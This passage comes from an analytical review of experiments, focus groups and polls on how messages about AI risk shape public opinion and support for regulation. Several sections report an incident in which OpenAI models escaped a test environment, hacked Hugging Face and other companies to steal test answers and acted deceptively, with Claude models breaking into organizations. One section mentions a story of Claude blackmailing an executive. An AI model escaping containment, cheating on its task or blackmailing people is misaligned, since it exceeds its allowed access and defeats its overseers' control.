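Responses depended heavily on the content of the message and hardly at all on its source. Both warnings lowered expectations for the environment by about 15% of the scale's length. The source made a significant difference to only one outcome, preference for AI-enabled fridges, which rose more when the good news came from scientists. With 14 outcomes and two messages, chance alone would produce one or two such results. According to one sentence in the paper's discussion, the source did make a difference, but that sentence contradicts the abstract and the results and is almost certainly missing a "not".

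The scientist's warning raised support for stricter rules significantly and the news article's did not, but the difference between them has an interval of roughly −2 to 11 points, so it isn't clear that scientists are better at winning support for regulation. The two versions together raised support by 5.4 points, or 3% of the scale, which is a borderline result (p = .053 in a two-sided test). As with the gloomy article in the media-framing experiment, views on regulation moved much less than the belief that the text addressed directly.

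The source mattered surprisingly little, given that people trusted scientists much more than news media. Before reading anything, the control group rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from news media at 47. Brodeur and colleagues had planned to check whether people who trusted scientists more responded more to scientists' warnings, but left this for later work.

The contrast between the sources was weak, however. The scientist had no name, university or photo, and a reader could miss the few words that differed. A newspaper reporting on AI's electricity use is presumably also relaying an expert's calculations. The texts were also mostly figures, which can seem reliable whoever supplies them. A forecast that AI will escape human control depends much more on the forecaster's judgment, so credibility may matter more there. The experiment shows that adding "according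 to a scientist" to a statistical message does little, but it doesn't show that Hinton's name adds nothing to a warning about extinction.

### When the audience are experts themselves

Field's survey of AI experts comes closer to testing how a famous expert's writing about catastrophe affects readers, because one of its four readings was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, including one about whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

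None of the readings clearly changed participants' answers, but Russell's got the best ratings for how plausible and convincing it was. Field concludes that experts generally received "expert-backed perspectives" better than alarming scenarios or media pieces.

That puts too much weight on Russell's standing. His text differed from the others in argument, tone and age as well as author. Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote two of the other readings, also had careers in technology. Some participants objected to the reasoning in the readings, especially to forecasts that extend a line on a graph. As in the AI Impacts polls, a good rating is also not evidence that a text changed anyone's mind.

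The participants were AI experts, so the result is limited evidence about the public. Two-thirds were academic researchers, and Field recruited most of the sample from authors at a major machine learning conference. Experts have less reason to defer to Russell because they can assess many of his claims themselves, and they may also judge him as a colleague. Field cites interviews by Vael Gates, who found that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers. A voter who has never heard of Russell might respond to his title, his argument or neither.

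Not all of these experts knew the risk in question well. Of the participants, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself. They could have learned from the readings, but the sample was too small to show whether they did.

### An expert warning or a real incident

No experiment appears to have randomly assigned some people to read about a real AI incident and others to read an expert warning. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a campaign test that replaced company leaders' warnings with the Hugging Face incident from one round to the next, but other parts of the script changed at the same time.

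A proper test would need at least three texts about the same danger. The first would report the Hugging Face incident without any expert comment. In the second, a well-known scientist would warn that AI systems could break out of their tests, without mentioning that some already had. In the third, the same scientist would describe the incident, which is how people often hear such news. A fourth text attributing the scientist's words to the head of an AI company would show whether self-interest weakens the warning. The groups would probably have to be much larger than the groups of about 430 people that Brodeur and colleagues used.

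## Message tests run for campaigns

Campaigns usually need results within weeks, so they test messages with methods that are quicker than survey experiments. These methods also measure something different than survey experiments do.

### Convincing an audience and changing its mind

In a message test, a firm shows people several wordings and asks which they find most convincing. In a dial test, participants listen to a script while holding a dial, often numbered from 0 to 100, and turn it up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. A computer averages the settings every second and draws a line for each group, such as conservative women. If the line drops at the words "federal agency", the campaign knows which sentence to rewrite, which it couldn't learn from a single rating at the end.

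Neither method shows whether anyone changed their mind, because people also give high marks to statements they already believe. *UK Compass*, a study of British opinion on AI, found that 85% of respondents want stronger laws to make AI safe. A script calling for such laws would probably score well in Britain without persuading anyone.

In an invented example, 70% of people who see no message support a law requiring safety tests for AI. Among people who read that chatbots should not harm children, 90% find the message convincing and 71% support the law. Among people who read about an AI system that escaped from a test, 55% find the message convincing and 76% support the law. A message test would favor the message about children because more people find it convincing, although it raises support by only 1 point and the message about the escape raises it by 6. In the AI Impacts polls, which used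 real arguments, readers' ratings also poorly predicted which texts changed their estimates.

Wilson writes that after reading an explainer on superintelligence, 52% of people became at least moderately more concerned about catastrophic risks and 56% became at least moderately more supportive of federal regulation. These people are almost certainly the 25 readers of the trillion-dollar company analogy in Wilson's pilot, since 13 and 14 out of 25 are exactly 52% and 56%. The figures therefore share the pilot's weaknesses. Even as an estimate of what such readers would say, the 52% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 34% to 70%.

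### From executives' warnings to a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, 2026. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

Engagious, an opinion research firm, expected a script to work best if it started with harms that people already worry about, used the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turned to regulation. In the first round, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

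While the firm was rewriting the script, the full extent of the Hugging Face incident became known. The second script dropped the three executives and explained in simple terms how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer saw future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

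The script that Engagious now recommends starts with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children. It then describes the incident, followed by future catastrophes and six policies, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. First-round participants had supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so if the incident helped, it did so mainly by making catastrophe seem plausible.

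Engagious does not say who paid for the work. It calls the case for regulation the "pro-safety" script and the case against it the "opposition" script, which suggests a client who wants regulation. It also says the opposition script contained many weak arguments, such as the claim that AI could be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children, so the recommended script's win is little evidence of how it would do against stronger arguments.

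### What else changed between the rounds

A clean comparison would change only the passage about catastrophe. Engagious changed several things.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to take catastrophe seriously | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face incident |
| Argument about AI's effect on people | AI makes people dumber | AI is dehumanizing |
| Science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Script admits that AI risk sounds like Hollywood |
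| Sessions | July 28 and 29 | August 13 and 20 |

The argument about dehumanization scored much better than the one it replaced. In the recommended script, it comes before the break-in, so participants may have been more receptive when they heard about the incident.

The script's reference to science fiction could also have helped. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that people don't take an AI takeover seriously because they associate it with killer robots and blockbuster heroes. A script that admits the resemblance may weaken that objection. Second-round participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and several other films, and Engagious suggests that the script may have prompted them to.

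Small changes in wording can matter too. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how*, which describes a tool for AI campaigners, warns that one word can lower support by 9 to 20 points. That figure comes largely from research on climate messages and may not apply to AI. But if it is roughly right, rewriting a script could easily change its scores, with or without a new incident.

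Dropping the three executives may have improved the message by itself, at least for conservatives, who had found them unconvincing. The two rounds therefore can't separate the benefit of adding a real case from that of removing the executives.

Another problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Engagious replaced the passages that did badly in July. Some may have done badly partly because the July groups happened to be skeptical, in which case new groups would probably have liked even the old passages better.

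Nobody assigned participants to the two scripts at random, and Engagious gives no group sizes, dial scores or effect size. Focus groups often have about ten people, which would mean around 40 in each round. Even an experiment with two random groups of 40 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least 0.63 standard deviations. That is twice the average advantage of vivid messages over dull ones in the research on other subjects. People in a focus group also hear one another's reactions and may echo them, so 40 participants provide less information than 40 separate interviews.

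The tests still suggest that ordinary people can follow an account of the incident and don't dismiss it as fiction. Engagious says it had not foreseen the need for a real example, so it probably wasn't looking for this result. But it had just rewritten the script, which gave it a reason to believe that the rewrite worked.

It could have learned more at little extra cost by choosing half of the August groups at random to hear the executives' warnings and using the same new script for all the groups otherwise.

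### Eighteen messages in competition

The study by Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, seems to support the opposite conclusion. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They set demographic quotas and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

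Trippenbach and colleagues used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the best and the worst. In one description, they say respondents judged which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. In another, they say respondents judged which messages they found most and least compelling. These criteria differ, and neither measures whether anyone acted.

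MaxDiff has an advantage over ordinary ratings because it makes respondents choose between messages. With ratings, someone can give every message 5 out of 5, which doesn't show which one they think is best. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the survey, so chance probably had little influence on the ranking of the 18 messages.

Jobs ranked first among the topics and children second, and the three messages about children did about equally well. Messaging on weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Respondents were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk scored lowest. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

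The message scores in Trippenbach and colleagues' study are purely relative, so they can't support the paper's conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. In the simplest version, a message's score is the share of times people picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the scores must average out to about zero. Some message would come first and another last whether all 18 greatly increased people's willingness to act or none had any effect. To measure how much the messages about existential risk achieve, researchers would need a control group that saw none of them.

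Ranking first also doesn't show that the jobs message would lead people to act politically. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own work with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. A worker who feels that way could easily pick the jobs message as the most compelling and still take no political action.

### Near harms and concrete examples

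According to Trippenbach and colleagues, people respond most to what feels "concrete and immediate" in their lives. By "concrete" they mean close to everyday experience, rather than specific. A warning that AI will replace office workers is concrete in this sense, even if it describes no actual case. The Hugging Face incident is an actual case, but the danger it illustrates is remote from most people's lives.

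| | General claim | Specific case |
|---|---|---|
| Near harm | Chatbots give dangerous medical advice | A chatbot told a retired teacher to stop taking her heart medication |
| Catastrophic danger | AI could escape human control | OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face |

The Seismic study mostly compared topics, which are the rows of this table. Engagious kept to the topic in the bottom row and used a specific case instead of warnings. So existential risk could do badly in the Seismic study and the Hugging Face story could do well in the Engagious study without the results conflicting.

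The two kinds of message may also succeed for different reasons. Parents don't need to be persuaded that harm to children matters, so a message about it can draw on an existing worry. But people often don't believe that loss of control could happen. A real incident can help persuade them, though they may still think it has little to do with them. Engagious' recommended script addresses both problems by starting with near harms and then turning to the incident.

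One of the 18 messages did resemble a concrete example: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It scored badly enough to pull down the average for the mental health theme. Without it, people picked messages on that theme as best and worst about equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues take this as a sign that vivid but detached storytelling works poorly. The evidence for that is very weak, because the story is one sentence long and has no name, date or source. The message also doesn't make clear what the reader should do. The result does show how much one message can affect a theme's score when the theme has only three.

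The team's focus groups repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides had been in the news in connection with chatbots. Survey respondents who remembered these deaths may have found any message about children and AI more compelling, even one that mentioned no specific case.

Google search data is similarly suggestive. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park later that year. They rose in August 2025, along with searches about AI and suicide, when Raine's death was in the news. The timing suggests that the case drew attention to regulation that expert warnings had not. But people also search for things they oppose, and other news that month may have contributed. Trippenbach and colleagues call search data volatile and say it does not necessarily predict lasting mobilization.

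### A trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, planned to measure action more directly. Its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described experiments in which different groups would read about different harms. The outcomes would include both intentions and behavior, such as signing a petition.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder, summarizes the trial that followed in March 2026. The trial was randomized and preregistered, with 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

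An index like this can make small differences look enormous. Suppose it sets the most effective harm at 100 and scores the others in proportion. If reading about environmental harms raised willingness to act by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale and reading about extinction raised it by 0.07, extinction would score 14. It would also score 14 if the effects were 0.05 and 0.007, which would be too small to matter to any campaign.

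More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is much better evidence of willingness to act than a rating, but the post doesn't break the figure down by harm, so we can't tell whether environmental messages produced more signatures than extinction messages did. If the trial had eight equal groups, as the proposal planned, each had about 430 people, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points between two groups.

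The post finds the same pattern in protests. About 300 people joined the largest demonstration by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures. That comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because marching through London takes much more effort than signing a petition. The residents also had a realistic chance of stopping a particular building near their homes.

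Still, the British trial and the Seismic survey used different methods in different countries, and extinction messages came last in both. This makes it more likely that general messages about extinction are relatively poor at mobilizing people. Messages about jobs came first in the Seismic survey but well behind environmental ones in the British trial. The Seismic survey didn't test environmental messages, so they might have come first there too.

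The trial compared types of harm, not specific incidents, but news of one incident may have affected its results. Participants expressed anger about child safety more often in their written answers during the week when the scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people used to make fake nude images, peaked. The timing is consistent with a prominent case quickly changing which harms people have in mind, but people who answered in other weeks are only a rough control group.

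The post also reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This is a correlation, like the link between vividness and worry in Ward's study, so campaigners can't assume that a message that makes people angrier would win more signatures.

### Blackmail, deception and escape

Campaigns seem to have published little randomized research on messages about AI systems that blackmail, deceive or escape. The closest randomized evidence still comes from the Doomsday packet, in which the story of Claude blackmailing an executive was only one of several readings.

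Organizations that advise campaigns can run such experiments. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research that combined interviews, a pilot survey and group discussions with experimental surveys. A campaign could take the same approach to the Hugging Face incident, using group discussions to find an account people understand and then an experiment to test whether it changes their views.

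Safe to Say cites a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters that tested pro-safety statements against pro-innovation ones, and reports that the pro-safety statements won by a factor of five to seven on every question. The margin is striking but easy to overinterpret, because the poll only shows which position voters prefer.

Safe to Say tests messages on 17 computer models of audiences such as journalists and political staffers, not on voters. Its purpose is to weed out bad wordings before a campaign tries them on people, and it describes itself as a screening tool that does not replace polling. Its evidence base includes the Seismic survey and the Social Change Lab trial, so if the simulated audiences prefer messages about jobs to messages about extinction, that may only reflect those two studies' findings.

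## Public opinion before and after AI systems escaped their tests in July 2026

Most people in Engagious' focus groups first heard of the Hugging Face incident from the firm's script. Outside focus groups, people hear about such cases from the news, if at all. National polls from before and after July 2026 are the main evidence on whether that news changed anyone's opinion of AI.

### The incident

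In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models in a closed environment. Without being told to, the models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had detected an autonomous attack, and OpenAI disclosed within days that its models were responsible. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the models had also hacked other companies. Anthropic then looked for similar cases and found that several of its Claude models had broken into three organizations from supposedly sealed test environments, as early as April. The known damage was small. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets.

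Experts disagreed about whether to call the AI system behind the break-in "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejects the word because the system was doing the task OpenAI had set and cheated at it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, accepts it in that the behavior went far beyond what OpenAI intended. A reader who agrees with Woodward might blame a careless company, while one who agrees with Hobbhahn might doubt that anyone can contain these systems. So even people who followed the story closely may not have changed their views in the same way.

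### What a before-and-after comparison needs

A comparison of two polls has no control group, so researchers have to use the earlier poll to estimate how people would have answered without the news. That works only if pollsters ask the same question of the same kind of sample both times, researchers know when people heard the news, and nothing else that could change opinion happens between the polls.

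Nobody outside the companies could have known before the disclosure that OpenAI's models were behind the attack, but the date by which most people had heard is unknown. The news was out by July 22, when the *Washington Examiner* published Rowe (2026), *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*. The story spread slowly. Fox Business published Stimson (2026), *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, on July 24, and CBS News published *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) on August 2.

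There was also other AI news that summer. On July 18, two days after Hugging Face's announcement, people in 42 states held 142 protests against data centers. On July 28, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. New York's governor had recently halted large new data centers for a year, and reports about AI and jobs continued all summer.

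In September the warnings became much more prominent. A researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. A poll from late September therefore measures opinion after both the incident and these warnings.

### Polls that are older than they look

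Several polls that came out after the incident can't reflect it, because the pollsters had finished interviewing before it happened.

On August 18 the Pew Research Center published McClain and Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. It reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 50% in 2025. But Pew surveyed the 3,488 respondents between June 22 and 28, more than three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Pew had recorded a large shift after the release of ChatGPT, when the share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It has stayed within two points of that level since.

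Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a larger change. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The break-in is unlikely to explain much of the rise, because Gallup almost certainly did most or all of its interviews before the break-in was disclosed. Semafor was already reporting the result on July 29, about a week after the disclosure. The 39% is also no higher than the 40% Gallup found in 2023. Over the same year, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79%, which suggests that views of AI worsened because of worry about jobs.

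The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best baseline. The center surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19, with 1,241 people answering both surveys. The second survey ended a few days before news of OpenAI's role came out. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States went from 41.9% in the first survey to 39.5% in the second, a change well within sampling error (95% interval −7.2 to 2.4 points).

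Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas, however, rose by 11.8 points in those four months, with an interval from 6.9 to 16.6. People's overall view of AI hardly changed over the same period, so general questions about AI could also miss an effect of the Hugging Face incident. The incident could have made people more worried about losing control of AI without changing how many of them call AI's impact negative.

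Annenberg interviewed its panel in two batches, one in late June and one from July 7 to 19. If the batches were random halves of the panel and the second had started two weeks later, one half would have answered before the disclosure and the other just after it, before most of the other news. Comparing the halves would then have been nearly an experiment, and much better evidence than the survey as it was run. But with about 660 people in each batch, the comparison could have reliably detected only a large effect, since a gap of less than about 7 points could have been chance.

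The Annenberg Public Policy Center does not seem to have published a later wave. Another wave would be valuable because the center surveyed mostly the same people twice before the disclosure.

### Questions that are not the same

Other polls do fall on both sides of the disclosure, but with questions that differ.

According to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 71% of Americans told The Economist and YouGov in May that AI development was moving too fast. In YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* (2026), which covers July 25 to 27, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. The 8-point drop is too large to be chance in polls of about 1,500 people. Taken at face value, it would mean that news that AI models had escaped and hacked a company made Americans more relaxed about the pace of AI.

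That is hard to believe, and YouGov more likely worded the question or the answer options differently. A survey published in June and cited by the Center for AI Safety had also found 63% saying that AI was advancing too quickly. So the share either fell by 8 points or stayed the same, depending on which earlier poll is used for comparison.

The July poll also found that 73% of Americans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions. About eight weeks earlier, three-quarters had said that AI was incapable of making them (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*). These figures show no sign that distrust jumped, but the first measures trust and the second measures perceived capability, and many respondents in late July may not have heard about the escapes yet.

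Comparing two polls by the same company can be just as misleading. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% of respondents said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% said a positive one. In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). The negative share rose 18 points among all respondents but fell from 78% to 58% among those who took a side. Neither comparison shows how opinion changed, because half of the September respondents took neither side, whereas nearly everyone in October chose between good and bad.

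Two Quinnipiac results also can't be compared, because they measure different concerns. In March, 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, and in September, 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival.

The poll questions closest to the incident have no earlier results for comparison, so we can't tell whether opinion on them changed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, provides a good baseline from before the incident. Between May 29 and June 3, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction,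 and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Repeating those questions would show whether either number has changed.

### The repeated question that spans the disclosure

Only one of these series includes the same question before and after the disclosure. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In the Quinnipiac poll released under the same title on September 30, 53% did. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times.

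If the September poll had about the same margin of error as the March poll, the interval for the change runs from roughly −7 to 3 points. A large rise is unlikely, even though the period includes the incident, the employees' letter and the executives' warnings. The share expecting more harm than good had risen sharply earlier, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. If it had kept rising at that rate, it would have reached about 61% by September.

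The incident may still have had an effect. Something else might have improved people's view of AI over the same months and hidden that effect. The question is also about respondents' own daily lives, and someone can be alarmed that AI models hacked a software company without expecting to be harmed themselves. In Clearer Thinking's study, people were much more worried about society than about themselves.

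The table puts the repeated questions side by side.

| Pollster | Answer | Earlier reading | Later reading | Spans the disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park (Pew) | More concerned than excited | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | No, both before |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Almost certainly not |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative impact on the US | 41.9% (February–March) | 39.5% (June–July) | No, both before |
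| Economist/YouGov | AI is moving too fast | 71% (May) | 63% (July) | Yes, but the wording probably differs |
| Quinnipiac | More harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | Yes |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) | No, both after |

### Could three points be chance?

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans in the latest Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month before and the highest since the question was first included in March.

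The September poll had 1,277 respondents. The August figure presumably comes from the core political poll that Ipsos (2026) ran from August 21 to 24, with 1,215. The calculation is the same as for the two groups of an experiment:

- Change: 39% − 36% = 3 points
- Standard error: √(0.36 × 0.64/1,215 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277) ≈ 1.9 points
- 95% confidence interval: 3 ± 1.96 × 1.9, or about −0.8 to 6.8 points

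This treats both polls as simple random samples. Ipsos reports slightly wider margins of error, 2.9 points in August and 3 in September, which widen the interval to about −1 to 7. If opinion hadn't changed, two polls like these would still differ by three points or more about one time in seven. Rounding adds uncertainty, since a change of anywhere from 2 to 4 points could appear as 36% and 39%.

Both polls contain sampling error, so the margin of error for a change between two polls of similar size is about 1.4 times that of a single poll, or roughly 4 points here. The three-point change is within that margin, though it would look borderline against the single-poll margin that readers often use.

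A record high is also weaker evidence of a change in opinion than it may seem. If Reuters/Ipsos has asked the question every month since March, September's reading is the seventh. Even if opinion had not changed, the latest of seven readings would be the highest one time in seven by chance.

Opinion may still have changed, because the interval includes a rise of 6 points as well as a rise of zero. Ipsos would have needed about 4,000 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 3 points. The Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac results point in opposite directions, but a rise of one or two points would be consistent with both.

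### How many people had heard

The break-in could only change the minds of people who had heard of it. No national poll seems to have asked how many Americans had, and Engagious' groups were too small to give an estimate. Even news of the Uber crash had reached only about 60% of US adults.

Without knowing how many Americans had heard of the incident, we can't tell how much it changed the views of those who had. Suppose the incident alone raised the negative share by 3 points. Among people who had heard of it, the share would have had to rise by 5 points if they made up 60% of Americans, or by 15 points if they made up only 20%. A 15-point rise is more than most of the experiments in this field would lead us to expect from a single story.

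By the same arithmetic, a real effect could go unnoticed. If 30% of people had heard about the escapes and the share of them with negative views of AI rose by 5 points, the national figure would rise by 1.5 points. Pollsters would need about 16,000 respondents before and another 16,000 after to have an 80% chance of detecting that, so ordinary monthly polls would miss it.

Asking people whether they had heard of the incident would help, although those who had would differ from the rest in other ways too. A panel survey can partly correct for this. Suppose, hypothetically, that the negative share among people who later heard of the incident was 45% in March, 44% in early July and 50% in August, while among everyone else it was 38%, 37% and 38%. The gap between the groups would have stayed at 7 points before the incident and grown to 12 afterwards. That would be decent evidence of an effect,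 provided the August interviews came before the September warnings, since the people who had heard of the incident would also have been the first to hear those warnings.

In the September poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Some were probably exaggerating, since it's easy to say yes to a question like that. But if the figure is roughly right, these warnings reached enough people to move a national poll. A 3-point rise overall would require a rise of only about 4 points among the people who had followed them.

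### The incident or the warnings

The order of events favors the warnings as the explanation for any rise between August and September.

| Date in 2026 | News | Polls |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack | Annenberg's second wave (until July 19) |
| By July 22 | OpenAI says its models were responsible | |
| July 25–27 | | Economist/YouGov |
| July 28 | AI company employees publish their letter | |
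| August 21–24 | | Reuters/Ipsos, probably the 36% |
| September | Resignation at Anthropic, calls for a slowdown | |
| September 16 | The incident returns to the news | |
| September 17–20 | | Reuters/Ipsos, 39% |
| September 30 | | Quinnipiac publishes its poll |

The August poll was taken a month after OpenAI's disclosure, so the 36% already includes anyone who reacted quickly to it. A rise after that poll can't be the public's first response to the news. The resignation and the calls for a slowdown, however, came between the two polls.

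Measuring the incident's immediate effect would require comparing August with the Reuters/Ipsos readings from March to July. None of those earlier readings can have been higher than 39%, because September set the record, but the figure could still have risen, fallen or stayed the same by August.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked rising worry in the United Kingdom in September to that week's warnings. In the United States, YouGov titled its article on an Economist/YouGov poll from September 18 to 21 *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). These polls coincide with the height of the coverage, but pollsters tend to explain a new result by the week's biggest story. The change may have begun earlier or had several causes. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares its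 results with 2023, so events at any point in the three years between could have contributed to the increase.

The incident could still have affected opinion in September. On September 16, the day before the Reuters/Ipsos interviews began, International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) covered researchers' claims that warning signs had appeared two months before the attack. It also covered OpenAI's admission that it should have responded faster to some early signs. Some people may have first heard of the break-in that week.

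The July incident may also have made the warnings more convincing. When the head of an AI company says the technology could escape human control, listeners who know that an AI system has already escaped a test have less reason to dismiss this as a sales pitch. Quinnipiac described its September poll as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", a phrase that combines the warnings with the incident. If the incident mattered mainly because it made the warnings believable, its effect would appear only after the warnings, and anyone looking only at the dates would wrongly attribute the whole effect to them.

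## Whether greater concern becomes support for regulation

In experiments that measured both, support for regulation has changed less than beliefs about AI. The gloomy article in the media-framing experiment affected views on regulation about a quarter as much as it affected expectations of AI. Roniger's articles on catastrophic risk also raised support for regulation, so messages can change policy views, but the effects tend to be small.

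Ward's stories raised concern by 0.06 points more than statistics did. If support for regulation again rose by a quarter as much as concern, the stories would raise support by about 0.015 points more than statistics, which is too small a difference for an ordinary survey to detect. The ratio could be higher for a story about an AI system that escapes its operators, because the need for rules is more obvious in that case.

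People can also want regulation without being very worried. The participants in Engagious' first focus groups backed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 57% of people who love AI want more regulation.

A frightening example may also fail to lead to a new law because most people already support regulation, which leaves few to persuade. And people who agree with a rule may not care enough about it for it to affect their vote.

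### How little room is left

In October 2026, 66% of Americans told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation of AI, and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was six points higher than in the organization's December 2025 poll, *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025). The Hugging Face incident, the executives' warnings and months of argument over data centers all happened between the two polls, so the rise can't be attributed to the incident.

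Support was already high before the incident, at 60% in December 2025. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, which used a differently worded question, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

A message can raise support above 66% only by persuading some of the other 34%. Winning over one in ten of them would raise support by 3.4 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need about 3,000 people in each group, far more than most experiments on AI messages have had.

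In Kestin and Soares' Harvard lecture audience, 93% already agreed before the lecture that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority, which left little room for an increase. Afterward, 96% agreed.

Yes-or-no questions make this problem worse, because they miss anyone who goes from mild to strong support.

### Standards, a ban or no regulation

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, about a month before the break-in became public. The institute campaigns for regulation, although it describes its research as independent. It made voters choose between two approaches at a time:

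- Mandatory standards would require companies to build safeguards into their most advanced models, including protections against bioweapons and against AI evading human control.
- No regulation would leave all responsibility for illegal activity with the people who use AI.
- A ban would make it illegal to build more powerful systems until research had shown them to be safe.

| Choice | First option | Second option |
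|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

The share choosing a ban was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative. This 42-point gap is much larger than the effect of any message on policy support in the AI risk experiments. Similarly, 57% of voters preferred to keep data centers out of their community when the alternative was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards. A poll that finds majority support for a ban may therefore mostly show that people dislike having no rules.

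The central questions in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) don't include the counterargument to regulation, although the institute says they do. The standards option mentions bioweapons and loss of control but no cost, such as slower innovation, and the no-regulation option mentions no benefit. Given this wording, it is unsurprising that respondents preferred standards.

Other questions in the survey did include critics' arguments, for example that the government might gain too much influence over private companies. Support was lower on these, at 71% for a bill requiring safety tests before release, 65% for a formal review process and 59% for national-security testing. The questions also covered different policies, so we can't tell how much the arguments reduced support. Majorities still backed all three policies after reading an objection.

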